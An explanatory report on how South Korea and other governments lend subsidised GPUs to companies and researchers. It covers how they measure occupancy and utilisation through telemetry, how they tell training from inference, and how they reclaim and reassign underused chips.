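# How governments monitor, reclaim and reassign subsidised GPUs

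## How governments lend out GPUs

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the chips that train and run most AI models. A public GPU pool is a stock of these chips that a government owns, rents or subsidises and lends to selected companies, universities and research institutes for free or far below the market price. South Korea and India have built large pools since 2025. Japan paid for GPU time for its model developers in 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have public computing programmes with overlapping aims.

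A government lends a project a set number of GPUs from a pool for a set period, such as 16 GPUs for six months. This grant is called an allocation, and the organisation that holds it is the recipient. If the recipient leaves the GPUs idle or uses them for something else, the government may end the access early (reclamation) and give the GPUs to another organisation (reassignment). How easily it can do this depends on who owns the GPUs, whose building houses them and what terms the recipient signed.

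### Chips, servers and cloud providers

Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens. A GPU performs many calculations at once, which suits AI training because it consists largely of simple calculations that can run in parallel. In *Computing Commons*, a study of public computing programmes for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, Davies and Vipra (2025) attribute the chips' importance for AI to this parallel processing. The Korean pool consists of chips from the American company Nvidia, listed here from oldest to newest: the H200, B200, B300 and Vera Rubin.

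Large programmes mostly lend GPUs by the server, a single computer that typically holds eight of them. Japan's economy ministry, METI, described one such server in *計算リソースについて* ("On computing resources"). It had eight H100s (the H200's predecessor), with 640 gigabytes of GPU memory in total, and a 3.2-terabit-per-second connection to the other servers. Developers need this connection because a large AI model does not fit on one server, so they spread the training across many servers that must constantly exchange results.

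A cloud provider is a company that houses servers like these and lets customers use them over the internet. The customer logs in, uploads data and code, and collects the results. The provider handles power, cooling and repairs.

### Why governments lend

Governments lend out GPUs mostly because of the price. In August 2026 a Korean official valued six months' rental of the GPUs for one team in the country's national AI model competition at about 40 billion won (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*). Few university labs or start-ups could pay even a fraction of that.

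Davies and Vipra found two somewhat conflicting aims behind programmes of this kind. The aims are national competitiveness, which favours giving a lot of computing power to a few strong firms, and wider access, which favours spreading it. Davies and Vipra also reported critics' worry that public money for computing ends up strengthening companies that already dominate the market. This worry is partly justified in South Korea, where the cloud companies that house the state's GPUs keep a good part of them for their own use.

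### Who owns the chips and who holds them

Davies and Vipra sort public computing into four types: computing the state provides directly for science in general, directly for AI in particular, through networks of smaller facilities, or through the market. To show what a government can take back, this section instead sorts programmes by who owns the chips (legal title) and who has them on site (physical custody). Three arrangements cover most of the new programmes.

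**The state owns the chips and a cloud provider houses them.** A joint plan by several ministries, 관계부처 합동's *'국가 AI역량 강화방안' 후속조치* (2025), set out this arrangement, the main one in Korea, in April 2025. Cloud companies compete for public money, and the winners buy the GPUs and install them in their own data centres. By agreement, a state agency, the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), owns the GPUs. In the first purchase, worth 1.46 trillion won, the ministry chose three companies. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, and NHN to Secure GPUs with 1.5 Trillion Won Budget*, Naver Cloud was to install 3,056 H200s, NHN Cloud 7,656 B200s and Kakao 2,424 B200s. When NHN Cloud opened its site in Seoul, DigitalToday, a Korean technology news outlet, described the equipment as a national asset under government allocation.

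A ministry official told The Asia Business Daily (*NHN, Naver Cloud, Kakao, and Coupang Join Bidding*) that the government would pay the providers no separate operating costs for five years but would let them use some of the GPUs for their own AI development or for business. The three companies installed 13,136 GPUs and the government uses 10,456 of them, so the companies kept 2,680, about a fifth.

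The second purchase was less favourable to the state. 최 (2026), in *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*, reported in June that it covered 9,704 GPUs at Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group for 2.08 trillion won. The government gets 6,376 of them, leaving about a third for the providers. Naver Cloud's own share is higher, as it may use 1,576 of its 4,120 GPUs in return for running the installation until 2031, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Secures Rights to Use 1,576 GPUs in Government Project*. More expensive hardware is a likely reason for the less favourable terms. The ministry considered the share offered for government use when it compared bids, as DigitalToday reported, but it also asked for the newest chips when memory prices were rising.

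**The state rents capacity.** The provider owns and holds the GPUs, and the government contracts to use a set number of them for a set number of months. South Korea rents GPUs to fill gaps until the ones it has bought arrive. In March 2026 the ministry sought providers to lease it at least 1,060 GPUs for industry and 960 for academic and public researchers, partly to support the private market in GPU services, according to DigitalToday. The terms suit smaller users, as companies can request from 1 to 16 GPUs. DigitalToday also reported that the research programme reserves 30 per cent of its resources for early-career researchers.

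**The state pays part of the price.** The recipient rents GPUs from a provider and the government covers some of the bill, either directly or through a voucher that the recipient spends with an approved provider. The government neither owns nor leases the chips. In South Korea, Busan Metropolitan City covers 90 per cent of the GPU server costs of local companies that it selects for one of its support tracks. Japan combined subsidy and bulk purchase in one scheme. Under METI's *計算リソースについて* (2024), every applicant had to propose its own deal with a provider, and the ministry would subsidise the fees. Applicants could also ask to use GPU capacity that the ministry secured in bulk.

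In the older, simpler model of public computing, a public body owns the machine and keeps it in a national laboratory or research institute. In February 2025, Davies and Vipra gave the US Department of Energy's supercomputers and the European Union's EuroHPC programme as general-purpose examples. They treated the UK's AI Research Resource and the US National AI Research Resource, then a pilot, as versions aimed at AI.

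South Korea's 관계부처 합동 plan raised the option of later transferring state-bought GPUs to a national AI computing centre, which a joint public-private company would run. Builders broke ground on the centre in August 2026, and it should open at the end of 2028, according to *정부, 내년 첨단 GPU 1.6만장 푼다…저활용 물량 회수·재배분* (이, 2026).

### From application to login in South Korea

The fullest public account of how an allocation works is the application guide of April 2026 for the state-owned GPUs, *「첨단 GPU 활용 지원 사업」 사용자 수시 모집 공모 안내서* (2026). It divides the work among four bodies and a committee:

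- The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) sets the strategy and the overall plan.
- NIPA turns the plan into a programme, appoints the operator, pays the bills and supervises.
- The Korea Association for ICT Promotion (KAIT) is the operator. It runs the calls for applications, collects fees, signs the agreements with recipients, monitors use and offers idle GPUs to new applicants.
- The cloud providers run the hardware, give recipients technical help, and carry out the actual granting and withdrawal of access.
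- An evaluation committee scores the applications, decides how many GPUs each project needs, and rules on reclamation and refunds.

Suppose a small company in Daejeon, outside South Korea's capital region, wants to train a model to spot defects on a production line. It can apply through a national web portal, which accepts applications from April to the end of November 2026 whenever GPUs are available. It can have one project for each of its AI products, and can request either 16 to 256 H200s or 16 to 128 B200s. The committee may assign the other type of GPU instead, with equivalent computing power, for example two B200 servers in place of four H200 servers. The company cannot apply if it already receives GPUs from a similar state programme, has a state-funded project whose budget includes GPU costs, or is in default on its debts or taxes.

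Experts then mark the proposal out of 100. Technical and social impact counts for 40 points, the contribution to the country's AI ecosystem for 30, and the applicant's competence and readiness for another 30. The readiness score covers whether the number of GPUs is reasonable and whether the applicant has a staged plan for using them. The Daejeon company gains one extra point for its location. Applicants who request at least 64 H200s or 32 B200s may also have an interview. The minimum score is 70, but a proposal that reaches it may still receive no GPUs, because KAIT allocates them from the highest score downwards.

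A successful company has two weeks to pay its contribution, and KAIT may cancel the selection if it misses the deadline. The fee is 800,000 won per B200 per month. For the minimum of two servers, that comes to:

16 GPUs × 800,000 won = 12.8 million won a month

A company whose chief executive is 39 or younger pays half, 6.4 million won. Universities and research institutes pay nothing, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Support 4,000 Government-Secured GPUs*, which put industry's fee at about 5 to 10 per cent of the market price. If that ratio holds for the April fee, the same 16 chips would cost between 128 and 256 million won a month on the open market.

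KAIT signs the agreement and releases the GPUs only after the payment. The company then keeps its 16 GPUs for the whole period, whether or not it has work for them on a given day. The period lasts at least one month and ends no later than 31 December 2026. The company may use the GPUs for research, development and training, but not to run a commercial service. It cannot choose the provider, and it buys any extra storage it needs from that provider. It can use the GPUs only remotely, because the rules don't let recipients move the hardware to a site of their choice.

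### The size of the Korean pool

Demand in the first round was about three times the supply. DigitalToday reported 514 applications for 13,712 GPUs. The ministry selected 159 projects and gave them 4,224 GPUs, an average of 27 each, or a little over three servers. Supply started in March 2026. Universities received 2,624 GPUs, industry 1,288 and research institutes 312. Universities got roughly 31 per cent of the 8,600 they had requested, and the other two groups together got about the same share of their requests.

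The fees bring in little money. If all 1,288 industry GPUs were B200s charged at the full rate, the income would be about 1 billion won a month, or 12 billion a year, against a purchase of 1.46 trillion. The fee is therefore not meant to recover the cost. At 5 to 10 per cent of the market price, it also gives users little reason to hand back an idle chip, and universities, which pay nothing, have no financial reason at all. A public pool therefore needs somebody to check for waste that a commercial customer paying full price would notice without being told.

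Government ministries also secured 2,832 GPUs at the end of March 2026 for 52 projects, which expert panels had picked from 121 proposals, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *국가 인공지능 혁신의 마중물, 국가 인공지능 사업 52개 과제 선정* (2026). The largest project is a self-driving model under the industry ministry, with 304 B200s. The weather agency has 128 for forecasting, and the oceans ministry has 64 for predicting ice and weather on Arctic shipping routes. Some projects start late, and the ministry planned to offer their idle GPUs to companies and researchers through the rolling applications that the Daejeon company would use.

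A ministry can also lend its GPUs to others. The Ministry of SMEs and Startups obtained 264 B200s and lends them free to small firms through NHN Cloud, according to OECD's *GPU provision measures under the National AI Project* (2026). A start-up may therefore get a B200 free from one ministry but pay 800,000 won a month for the same model from another.

NIPA plans to distribute 16,832 GPUs in 2027. In November 2026, 최 (2026) reported in *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "모두의 AI, 산업 플랫폼으로"⋯KTX 예매 등 AI 에이전트 연계* that 10,456 of these were already in service and that the other 6,376, a mix of B300s and Vera Rubins, would enter service during 2027. NIPA considers the full stock equivalent to 23,688 B200s. It will divide the GPUs among the national AI model competition, the ministries' projects, and applicants from industry, universities and institutes. It will favour applicants who already have their training data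 and staff in place.

*과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026) reports that the 2027 budget proposal includes 3.85 trillion won for another 10,000 or so chips of the Vera Rubin class. That is around 385 million won per GPU, including its share of the servers and other equipment, compared with about 111 million in the first purchase and 214 million in the second. Each newer chip does far more work, but leaving one idle also wastes more public money.

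### India's portal and its approval committee

India lends on a larger scale and with a lighter subsidy. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees (about 104 billion) and a target of at least 10,000 GPUs, according to OECD's *IndiaAI Compute Capacity*. The mission's portal opened in March 2025 and offers around 40,000 GPUs, according to Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India*. India mainly subsidises the price of computing, with private data-centre operators such as Yotta and Tata Communications supplying it and the state paying up to 40 per cent of the price.

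Small businesses, public bodies, government-recognised start-ups with AI experience, and researchers with an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with five or more citations each) may apply. Requests below 5,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour) receive automatic approval on a monthly cycle. Larger requests go to the Program Monitoring and Evaluation Committee. A single eight-GPU server running for a 30-day month uses 5,760 GPU-hours, so a request for even one such server full-time for a month goes to the committee. South Korea's minimum allocation of 16 GPUs would reach the limit in about 13 days.

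Takshashila, an Indian policy institute, argues that the subsidy replaces a financial barrier with an administrative one, and suggests that slow approvals may explain the portal's low take-up. It would prefer vouchers that start-ups could spend immediately with any provider that meets open standards, provided the start-ups publish the resulting models and data. The objection is fair about speed, but a government that gives away something scarce still has to choose among applicants, and automatic vouchers would only postpone the checks.

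India's electronics and IT ministry was also reportedly considering taking a stake of 2 to 4 per cent in start-ups that received GPU grants. One candidate, Soket AI Labs, was open to giving up a stake in exchange for 2,000 GPUs to train a language model with 120 billion parameters. Some investors saw a conflict of interest, because the government would own part of the companies it was choosing to support. A stake would let the state benefit if a start-up succeeded, but would not by itself give it more control over the chips.

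### Ending access without seizing hardware

NIPA keeps control of the chips because recipients connect to them remotely. In October 2026 it opened a free 43-day trial of 480 B300s. *최신 엔비디아 B300 GPU 480장 산·학·연에 '첫' 지원* (최, 2026) describes the same terms as the April guide: recipients use the computing power of one to four servers for a set period but don't receive any equipment.

A government's options depend on how it supplies the GPUs. If it only subsidises the price, it can stop paying, but the company may keep using them at full price because its contract is with the provider. If the government rents capacity, it can reassign that capacity to another user until the lease runs out. If it owns the chips, as in South Korea's main programme, it can keep reassigning them for as long as they work and the provider houses them. The provider closes one recipient's access and opens another's while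 the servers stay in place, so nobody has to trace the chips or collect them from the recipient's premises.

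## Measuring how allocated GPUs are used

Before the evaluation committee takes GPUs away from a project, it needs evidence that they were idle or used for unapproved work. The government receives a monthly percentage based on readings from the chips, along with the recipient's written reports. Several organisations handle the numbers before they reach the government, and their choices about what to count can determine whether a project keeps its GPUs.

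### From the chip to the ministry

Telemetry means the readings a GPU automatically takes of itself, such as its activity, memory use, temperature and power draw. Data centres with Nvidia chips can collect these readings through the company's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM). According to Nvidia, DCGM provides activity readings once a second by default and at most ten times a second.

These readings identify a chip but not a project, so somebody has to match them with a record of who held the chip at the time. In *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) did this on a university research cluster of 319 GPUs. They put a small program on each server that stored the readings ten times a second. About once an hour, it also collected job records from the scheduler, the software that queues users' jobs and assigns them to GPUs. Measuring use in this detail takes little computing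 power or storage, since the program used about 0.9 per cent of one processor core and 1.5 gigabytes of storage per server per day.

Allocations in the Korean pool are fixed, so matching a chip to a project is easy, but matching a chip to a particular job may be harder because a recipient that runs its own scheduler on those servers also keeps the list of jobs.

The provider may depend on the recipient for usage readings. Kakao, which houses some of the state's GPUs, offers its ordinary cloud customers a monitoring service that covers utilisation, memory use, temperature and idle time, according to KakaoCloud's *AI Insight Overview*. The main readings are missing unless somebody installs a collection tool in the customer's environment, according to KakaoCloud's *Metric Exporter 설치* ("Installing Metric Exporter"). An operator that relied on a tool like this would have to treat missing readings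 as unknown rather than zero, because otherwise an installation mistake would look like an idle GPU.

KAIT, which operates the Korean programme, monitors GPU use in real time. Under the April application guide, *「첨단 GPU 활용 지원 사업」 사용자 수시 모집 공모 안내서*, the halfway check is also partly based on each recipient's usage rate for the previous month. NIPA, which supervises KAIT, can ask recipients for data on their GPU use, and recipients must cooperate. The science ministry, which plans the programme and is least involved in running it, mainly needs totals.

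Usage data loses most of its detail by the time it reaches a committee. A provider that takes nine readings a second from each of 16 GPUs collects about 373 million values in 30 days, but a committee member may see only a single percentage.

### Occupancy and utilisation

That percentage could be occupancy or utilisation, which are both common measures. Occupancy is the share of allocated GPU-hours in which a job holds a GPU, whether or not the GPU is computing. Utilisation is the share of those hours in which the GPU is computing.

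Occupancy = GPU-hours held by jobs ÷ GPU-hours allocated

Utilisation = GPU-hours spent computing ÷ GPU-hours allocated

Suppose the company in Daejeon has its minimum allocation for 30 days:

16 GPUs × 24 hours × 30 days = 11,520 GPU-hours

Its jobs hold eight of the GPUs for 15 days, or 2,880 GPU-hours. The GPUs compute for 60 per cent of that time, or 1,728 GPU-hours.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Against a 20% cut-off |
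|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy | 2,880 ÷ 11,520 | 25% | passes |
| Utilisation of the whole allocation | 1,728 ÷ 11,520 | 15% | fails |
| Utilisation while a job holds the GPU | 1,728 ÷ 2,880 | 60% | passes |

The 20 per cent cut-off comes from NIPA, which intends to demand a usage plan from recipients who stay at or below it for their first two months, as 최 reported. The Daejeon company did the same work in every row of the table, but it would get a warning only if NIPA measured utilisation across the whole allocation.

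The 60 per cent figure reflects how some cluster operators define utilisation. In *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, Ai2, an American AI research institute that manages thousands of GPUs, defines it over the lifetime of a job. This definition helps engineers check whether a job runs well, but it can't be used to find idle chips because it leaves out GPUs that no job used, such as the eight that the Daejeon company never touched.

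Ai2 also counts only the time when hardware was working when it calculates occupancy. If one of the Daejeon company's two servers broke down for five days while idle, 960 GPU-hours would be excluded. Occupancy would rise from 25 to 27 per cent and utilisation from 15 to 16 per cent. This small difference could decide a case close to the cut-off, and a recipient should not be held responsible for a provider's faulty server.

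Boston University (2026) publishes both occupancy and utilisation for the GPUs of its data science faculty. From July to September 2026, researchers reserved 60 per cent of the capacity, or 49,437 GPU-hours, and used 26,601 of those hours. The university reports an average utilisation of 54 per cent, which is the share of reserved hours that were used. As a share of the full capacity of about 82,400 GPU-hours, utilisation was 32 per cent.

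Korean officials and journalists use several terms that have no published definition and may or may not refer to the same measure. The April guide uses "usage rate" (사용률), while NIPA's plan for the 20 per cent rule uses 활용률, which also translates as "utilisation rate". *정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백* (남 and 한, 2026) reported an "operating rate" (가동률) for a state computing programme, and Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused* gave the share of GPUs "in use".

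The guide ranks heavy users by the sum of their GPUs' usage rates, and it bans programs that only push up an accelerator's utilisation. Both rules suggest that KAIT looks at an activity reading for each GPU, which would make the usage rate closer to utilisation than to occupancy. The guide should define the usage rate clearly, because recipients' allocations can depend on it.

Activity is a better measure than occupancy, because a job can occupy a GPU without doing anything. At Ai2, some researchers kept such jobs running so that they could start debugging without a wait, and those GPUs counted as fully occupied.

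### What a high reading means

A programme that measures utilisation must also choose a counter, and the most familiar one can overstate use. Nvidia's standard command-line tool, nvidia-smi, shows the share of time in which the GPU is running any program or copying data. But a GPU contains many separate processing units, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), and the A100 chips in the university cluster have 108 each. Sheinberg and colleagues ran an endless loop on different numbers of SMs and compared the counters. They found that a job on a single SM could show 100 per cent utilisation while using less than 1 per cent of the SMs.

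DCGM has more exact counters. Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference*, from an AI research institute at Harvard University, defines three that matter here:

- **SM activity** is the share of clock cycles in which an SM has at least one group of threads in progress.
- **Tensor activity** is the share of cycles in which the tensor cores are working. These circuits multiply matrices and do most of the arithmetic in AI training.
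- **Memory activity** is the share of cycles in which the GPU's memory is moving data. In practice it peaks at about 80 per cent.

Compute utilisation on the university cluster, measured by SM activity, averaged 29 per cent over ten days in autumn 2024, and half of the jobs averaged below 5 per cent. Jobs that needed several GPUs still waited in the queue for a median of two days. Jobs that never used their GPU took up only 2.8 per cent of the reserved time, so a search for completely idle jobs would have missed most of the spare capacity.

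High SM activity doesn't guarantee efficient computation either, because threads count as in progress while they wait. According to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026), a GPU can look busy but get little done when it is waiting for its memory, waiting for other GPUs to catch up, or running stalled code.

Engineers at Nvidia have proposed a measure that comes closer to the work done. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, multiply tensor activity by the chip's clock speed relative to its maximum:

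Efficiency ≈ tensor activity × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

If the tensor cores are active for half of the cycles and the chip runs at 80 per cent of its top speed, multiplying the two gives an efficiency of about 40 per cent. This formula requires no information about the model and no change to the user's code. Across 608 training jobs, its results had a correlation of 0.78 with the efficiency that the jobs' own software reported (1 would be a perfect correlation).

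Some of the mismatch came from errors in the jobs' own figures. One job on 288 GPUs reported 54 per cent efficiency, which seemed to place it among the best in the fleet, but the hardware counters showed 26 per cent. Its software had overcounted the arithmetic that the model required. A government that asks recipients how efficiently they use their GPUs should expect such errors even when nobody intends to mislead.

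Low efficiency is nevertheless a poor reason to take GPUs away. In a two-week review of several large clusters inside Nvidia, training jobs averaged about 20 per cent efficiency, below the healthy range of 35 to 50 per cent. If NIPA's cut-off were applied to this measure, an average training job at Nvidia would be at risk of a warning. The formula also leaves out work done outside the tensor cores, so some scientific simulations would score close to zero even while keeping the chip busy. A low score is a better reason to offer the recipient technical help, which the Korean providers already have a duty to give.

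### What recipients have to report

Counters can't show whether the Daejeon company's model finds defects, so Korea also asks for written evidence during the project, at its end and for years afterwards. Suppose the company's agreement runs from 1 May to 31 December 2026.

Around 31 August, halfway through the period, the company submits an interim report and evidence of its progress. Reviewers look at how far the work has got, what the company has built and what it plans to do next. If the project is far behind, the company can lose its agreement and its GPUs.

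The final report is due within a month of the project's end, by 31 January 2027. Experts assess the results, such as a prototype or a commercial product, and give the project one of five grades, from "very good" (90 points or more) to "very poor" (below 60). A good grade can help the company's next application, and a poor one can lead to penalties. A company that has to stop early must report on its work up to that point in the same detail.

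KAIT also plans to survey the company every year for five years after the agreement ends, until the end of 2031, to see whether the project had long-term results. The surveys can show whether the committee picks the right projects, but they can't recover wasted computing time, because other projects will have had the GPUs for years by then.

The usage figures and the reports make up for each other's weaknesses. The figures arrive every month, whereas the Daejeon company's first report comes after four months. But a project can keep its GPUs busy with a badly designed experiment, and only someone who reads the results will notice.

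Reviewers can also compare the company's final report with the counters. If the report described a training run that should take 10,000 GPU-hours and the counters showed 1,728, the company would need to explain the difference. If the model worked well despite the low count, it is more likely that the company asked for too many GPUs.

### Telling training from other work

The Korean rules ban commercial services and also inference, which means running a finished model, for example to answer customers' questions. To enforce a rule like this, an operator has to know what kind of work a GPU is doing as well as how much.

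*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that the billing records and basic technical data cloud providers already hold are probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much computation it has used. It added that a provider can't check which data went into the training, or which tests the customer ran on the model, without access to the customer's code and data.

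Training and inference both use a forward pass, in which the model processes its input. Training also requires a backward pass, in which the software works out how each of the model's parameters should change, and then an update to those parameters. Because the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*).

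Training and inference also differ in how their power use changes over time. A large training run draws close to full power for days or months, while power use for public inference rises and falls with users' daily and weekly routines, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). Training also causes many GPUs to reach peak power at the same time. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centres in which these peaks left about 3 per cent of power capacity unused, compared with 21 per cent under inference.

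Rahman and Tajdari tested whether ordinary GPU telemetry can distinguish training from everything else. They made 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, including the H200 and B200 of the Korean pool. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the other 185 included scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle GPUs. Every second they recorded nine standard readings, including power, temperature and memory use. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to label short stretches of the recordings as training or not.

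With 30-second stretches, the classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It mistook 3.06 per cent of non-training work for training and missed 1.1 per cent of the training. When Rahman and Tajdari tested it on a GPU model they had left out of the examples it had learned from, accuracy was at least 99.4 per cent. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest of the unfamiliar workloads that they had deliberately disguised.

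The test used about 117 GPU-hours on machines with up to eight GPUs. The Daejeon company's 16 GPUs would run for that many GPU-hours in less than eight hours. Months of use by actual recipients will include kinds of work that the test didn't.

Even a small error rate adds up over a month. A GPU that trains without a break for 30 days produces 86,400 half-minute stretches of activity. If the classifier labelled 1.1 per cent of them as something other than training, an operator looking for banned inference would have about 950 false leads from a GPU that was only training. The errors would probably cluster in particular jobs. Whether or not they do, an operator should act only on a pattern that lasts for hours or days.

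In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured current by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces at ten million samples a second, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models it was not trained on. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power when the software updates the parameters, because the chip is mostly moving data at that point.

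Such a probe is very useful to an inspector who doesn't trust a data centre's operator, because the inspector owns the probe. But it requires physical access to the hardware and probably a regular presence on site, and nobody yet knows how well results from one H200 carry over to other chips. The probe is hard to justify for a pool that the state owns, because the provider works for the government and can already take readings from the chips.

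*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for detecting training from the electricity supply of an entire facility. When many GPUs train one model, they alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The method follows this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down, and it needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. In simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 per cent of the cases without a main training run.

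Judging each five-minute window separately with a 1 per cent error rate would produce about three false alarms a day, so Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows into one verdict on the whole period. This method raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days in which inference took the place of the main training run.

The evidence for detecting training from a data centre's power use is weaker than for the other two methods, because all the power data came from a model of a data centre and no one has checked the inference part of that model against real measurements. The method looks for a rhythm in power use, but large batches of inference can produce a rhythm similar to that of training. It would also be of little use to KAIT, because Korean data centres house many projects that are all allowed to train, and a meter on the building can't show which of them caused the rhythm.

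None of these methods can identify what a model is for. A model for spotting factory defects and a shopping chatbot of the same size may produce the same readings on a power meter or an activity counter. Detecting inference doesn't prove a breach either, because researchers have to run a model to test it, and some training methods have the model produce thousands of answers and learn from their scores.

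The daily pattern of use may be more informative than the label. Inference that rises every morning and falls every night looks like a service with customers. This would justify asking the recipient whether it runs one, and the answer would have to come from its documents, staff or product.

### What monitoring can expose

Recipients have good reason to care what the monitoring collects. The Daejeon company's training data may include pictures of a customer's production line, and its model may be its main asset. The nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari used contain neither the data nor the model, only physical effects such as heat, power and the amount of memory in use.

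More detailed readings carry a greater risk of exposing users' models and data. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers recovered the structure and parameters of AI models from physical signals, or reconstructed users' text from traces of a model's internal activity. Ten million samples a second might reveal such information, but a monthly average of GPU activity reveals almost none. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that monitoring must not leak a model's design, its training data or the workings of an application. An operator that only wants to find idle GPUs should therefore keep to coarse readings.

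Even coarse telemetry is commercially sensitive because it shows when a company starts a large training run, how long the run lasts and when its GPUs are idle. In Korea, the provider that can see this data may also be a competitor, since it can develop AI on its own share of the GPUs. A sensible rule would let providers use recipients' telemetry only to run and monitor the service.

One way to protect users' privacy is to combine their usage data before anybody sees it. *Penrose* (2025) describes a system that adds up encrypted activity data from many GPUs, so that a chip designer can learn how its products are used without seeing any individual user's data. The paper reports a test on 32 GPUs with 154 applications. A ministry could publish national statistics this way, but it couldn't use them to decide which GPUs to reclaim, because they wouldn't show which project had left its GPUs idle.

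Checking what GPUs are used for is harder to reconcile with confidentiality, because the conclusive evidence is in the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data encrypted or sealed off from the provider while the chip works on it, might help. With further development, it might let a customer prove a specific fact, such as which dataset its model was trained on, without showing the provider anything else. Until that works, an operator with a serious suspicion has to ask to see the code and data or decide without them.

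A recipient may also want to challenge a reading. Monfared and colleagues note that even high-end current commercial GPUs, such as the H100, have no built-in usage log that would reveal tampering. In a dispute, the committee would have to rely on the provider's stored readings and any job records the recipient had kept, so a recipient close to the cut-off would benefit from keeping those records.

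The Korean guide applies the country's personal data law to the programme, but that law does not protect trade secrets. The guide also requires recipients to give NIPA "related information" along with their usage data on request, and sets no limit on what that covers. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, which documents the company's own fleet-monitoring service, is more precise. It lists the data that the software collects from each machine and gives a reason for every item. KAIT could publish a similar list, together with the formula for the usage rate, before recipients sign their agreements.

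## Taking back underused GPUs and giving them to others

South Korea's rules have let the government take back underused GPUs since at least March 2026, but recipients could not tell what level of use counted as too low. On 26 November 2026, NIPA proposed a threshold of 20 per cent in its plan for 2027.

### How the Korean rule developed

Under 과학기술정보통신부's *「첨단 GPU 활용 지원 사업」 사용자 모집(26-1차) (산업계 대상) 공고문* (2026), the science ministry's March call for companies, a recipient could lose its GPUs for underuse only if its use was both less than planned and below a certain level, which the ministry did not specify.

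The April guide, *「첨단 GPU 활용 지원 사업」 사용자 수시 모집 공모 안내서*, treats the conditions separately. Use below the ministry's unstated level can lead to reclamation "after the relevant procedures". Use below what the user planned leads first to a notice and then to reclamation. This seems to broaden the rule. Suppose the company in Daejeon planned to keep its GPUs computing 80 per cent of the time but managed only 45 per cent. In March it would have been safe as long as 45 per cent was above the ministry's level, but in April it could have received a notice even so.

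The ministry announced similar terms for other ministries' projects. According to Shin & Kim, it would check their GPU use every month and take back GPUs from projects that fell short of their plans. DigitalToday reported that it could also take back GPUs if utilisation fell.

Measuring use against a plan allows for periods when a project doesn't need its GPUs. A company that planned to spend April preparing data is still on plan if its GPUs are idle that month. But the recipient writes the plan, so a cautious applicant can promise very little. The committee also has to decide case by case how large a shortfall is acceptable.

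NIPA's 20 per cent threshold removes some of that discretion, although two press reports of the announcement differ on how it would work. According to 최, a recipient whose use was 20 per cent or less in the first two months would first have to submit a usage plan. If use stayed low, the recipient would have to explain why, and a review would follow before NIPA took the GPUs back and reassigned them. According to 이's shorter report, use below 20 per cent for any two consecutive months would lead directly to the explanation and review.

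The difference matters for projects that start well and then stall. The rule as 이 describes it would apply to a company that trains a model for five months and then abandons it, but a rule limited to the first two months would not. The longer account is probably the better guide to the steps, but it describes them as something NIPA is still working towards, so the final terms may differ.

The AI data centre in Gwangju, a smaller public programme in South Korea, can act faster when a recipient has stopped using its GPUs. Under its 2026 terms, set out in 인공지능산업융합사업단(AICA)'s *2026년『AI 데이터센터 서비스』이용자 정기모집 공고문* (2025), the centre regularly checks average utilisation and may reduce or take back an allocation whose use falls below a set level, which it explains to recipients when they sign. It may also immediately drop a recipient that has barely used the service for a month. A similar rule would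 help NIPA, because a project with zero utilisation needs much less discussion than one at 18 per cent.

### One project from first warning to reclamation

Suppose the Daejeon company receives 16 GPUs on 1 March 2027 for the rest of the year, but its pictures of factory defects arrive late. Its GPUs compute for 12 per cent of March and 18 per cent of April. The table applies the longer version of the procedure to this case. The dates and usage figures are assumptions.

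| Date in 2027 | What happens | GPU-hours unused since 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | The company ends its first month at 12% | 10,500 |
| 30 April | It ends its second month at 18% | 19,900 |
| May | NIPA asks for a usage plan, but use stays at 15% | 30,000 |
| June | The company explains the delay, the committee decides to take the GPUs back, and the provider closes access on the 30th | 39,800 |
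| 14 July | The next recipient pays its contribution and gets access | 45,200 |

By mid-July, the 16 GPUs have been available for about 52,200 GPU-hours and have computed for 7,000 of them. The first purchase cost about 3,200 won per GPU-hour when spread over five years and the GPUs that the government uses, so the unused time in the table would have cost around 144 million won. The company would have paid about 51 million won in fees at the 2026 rate.

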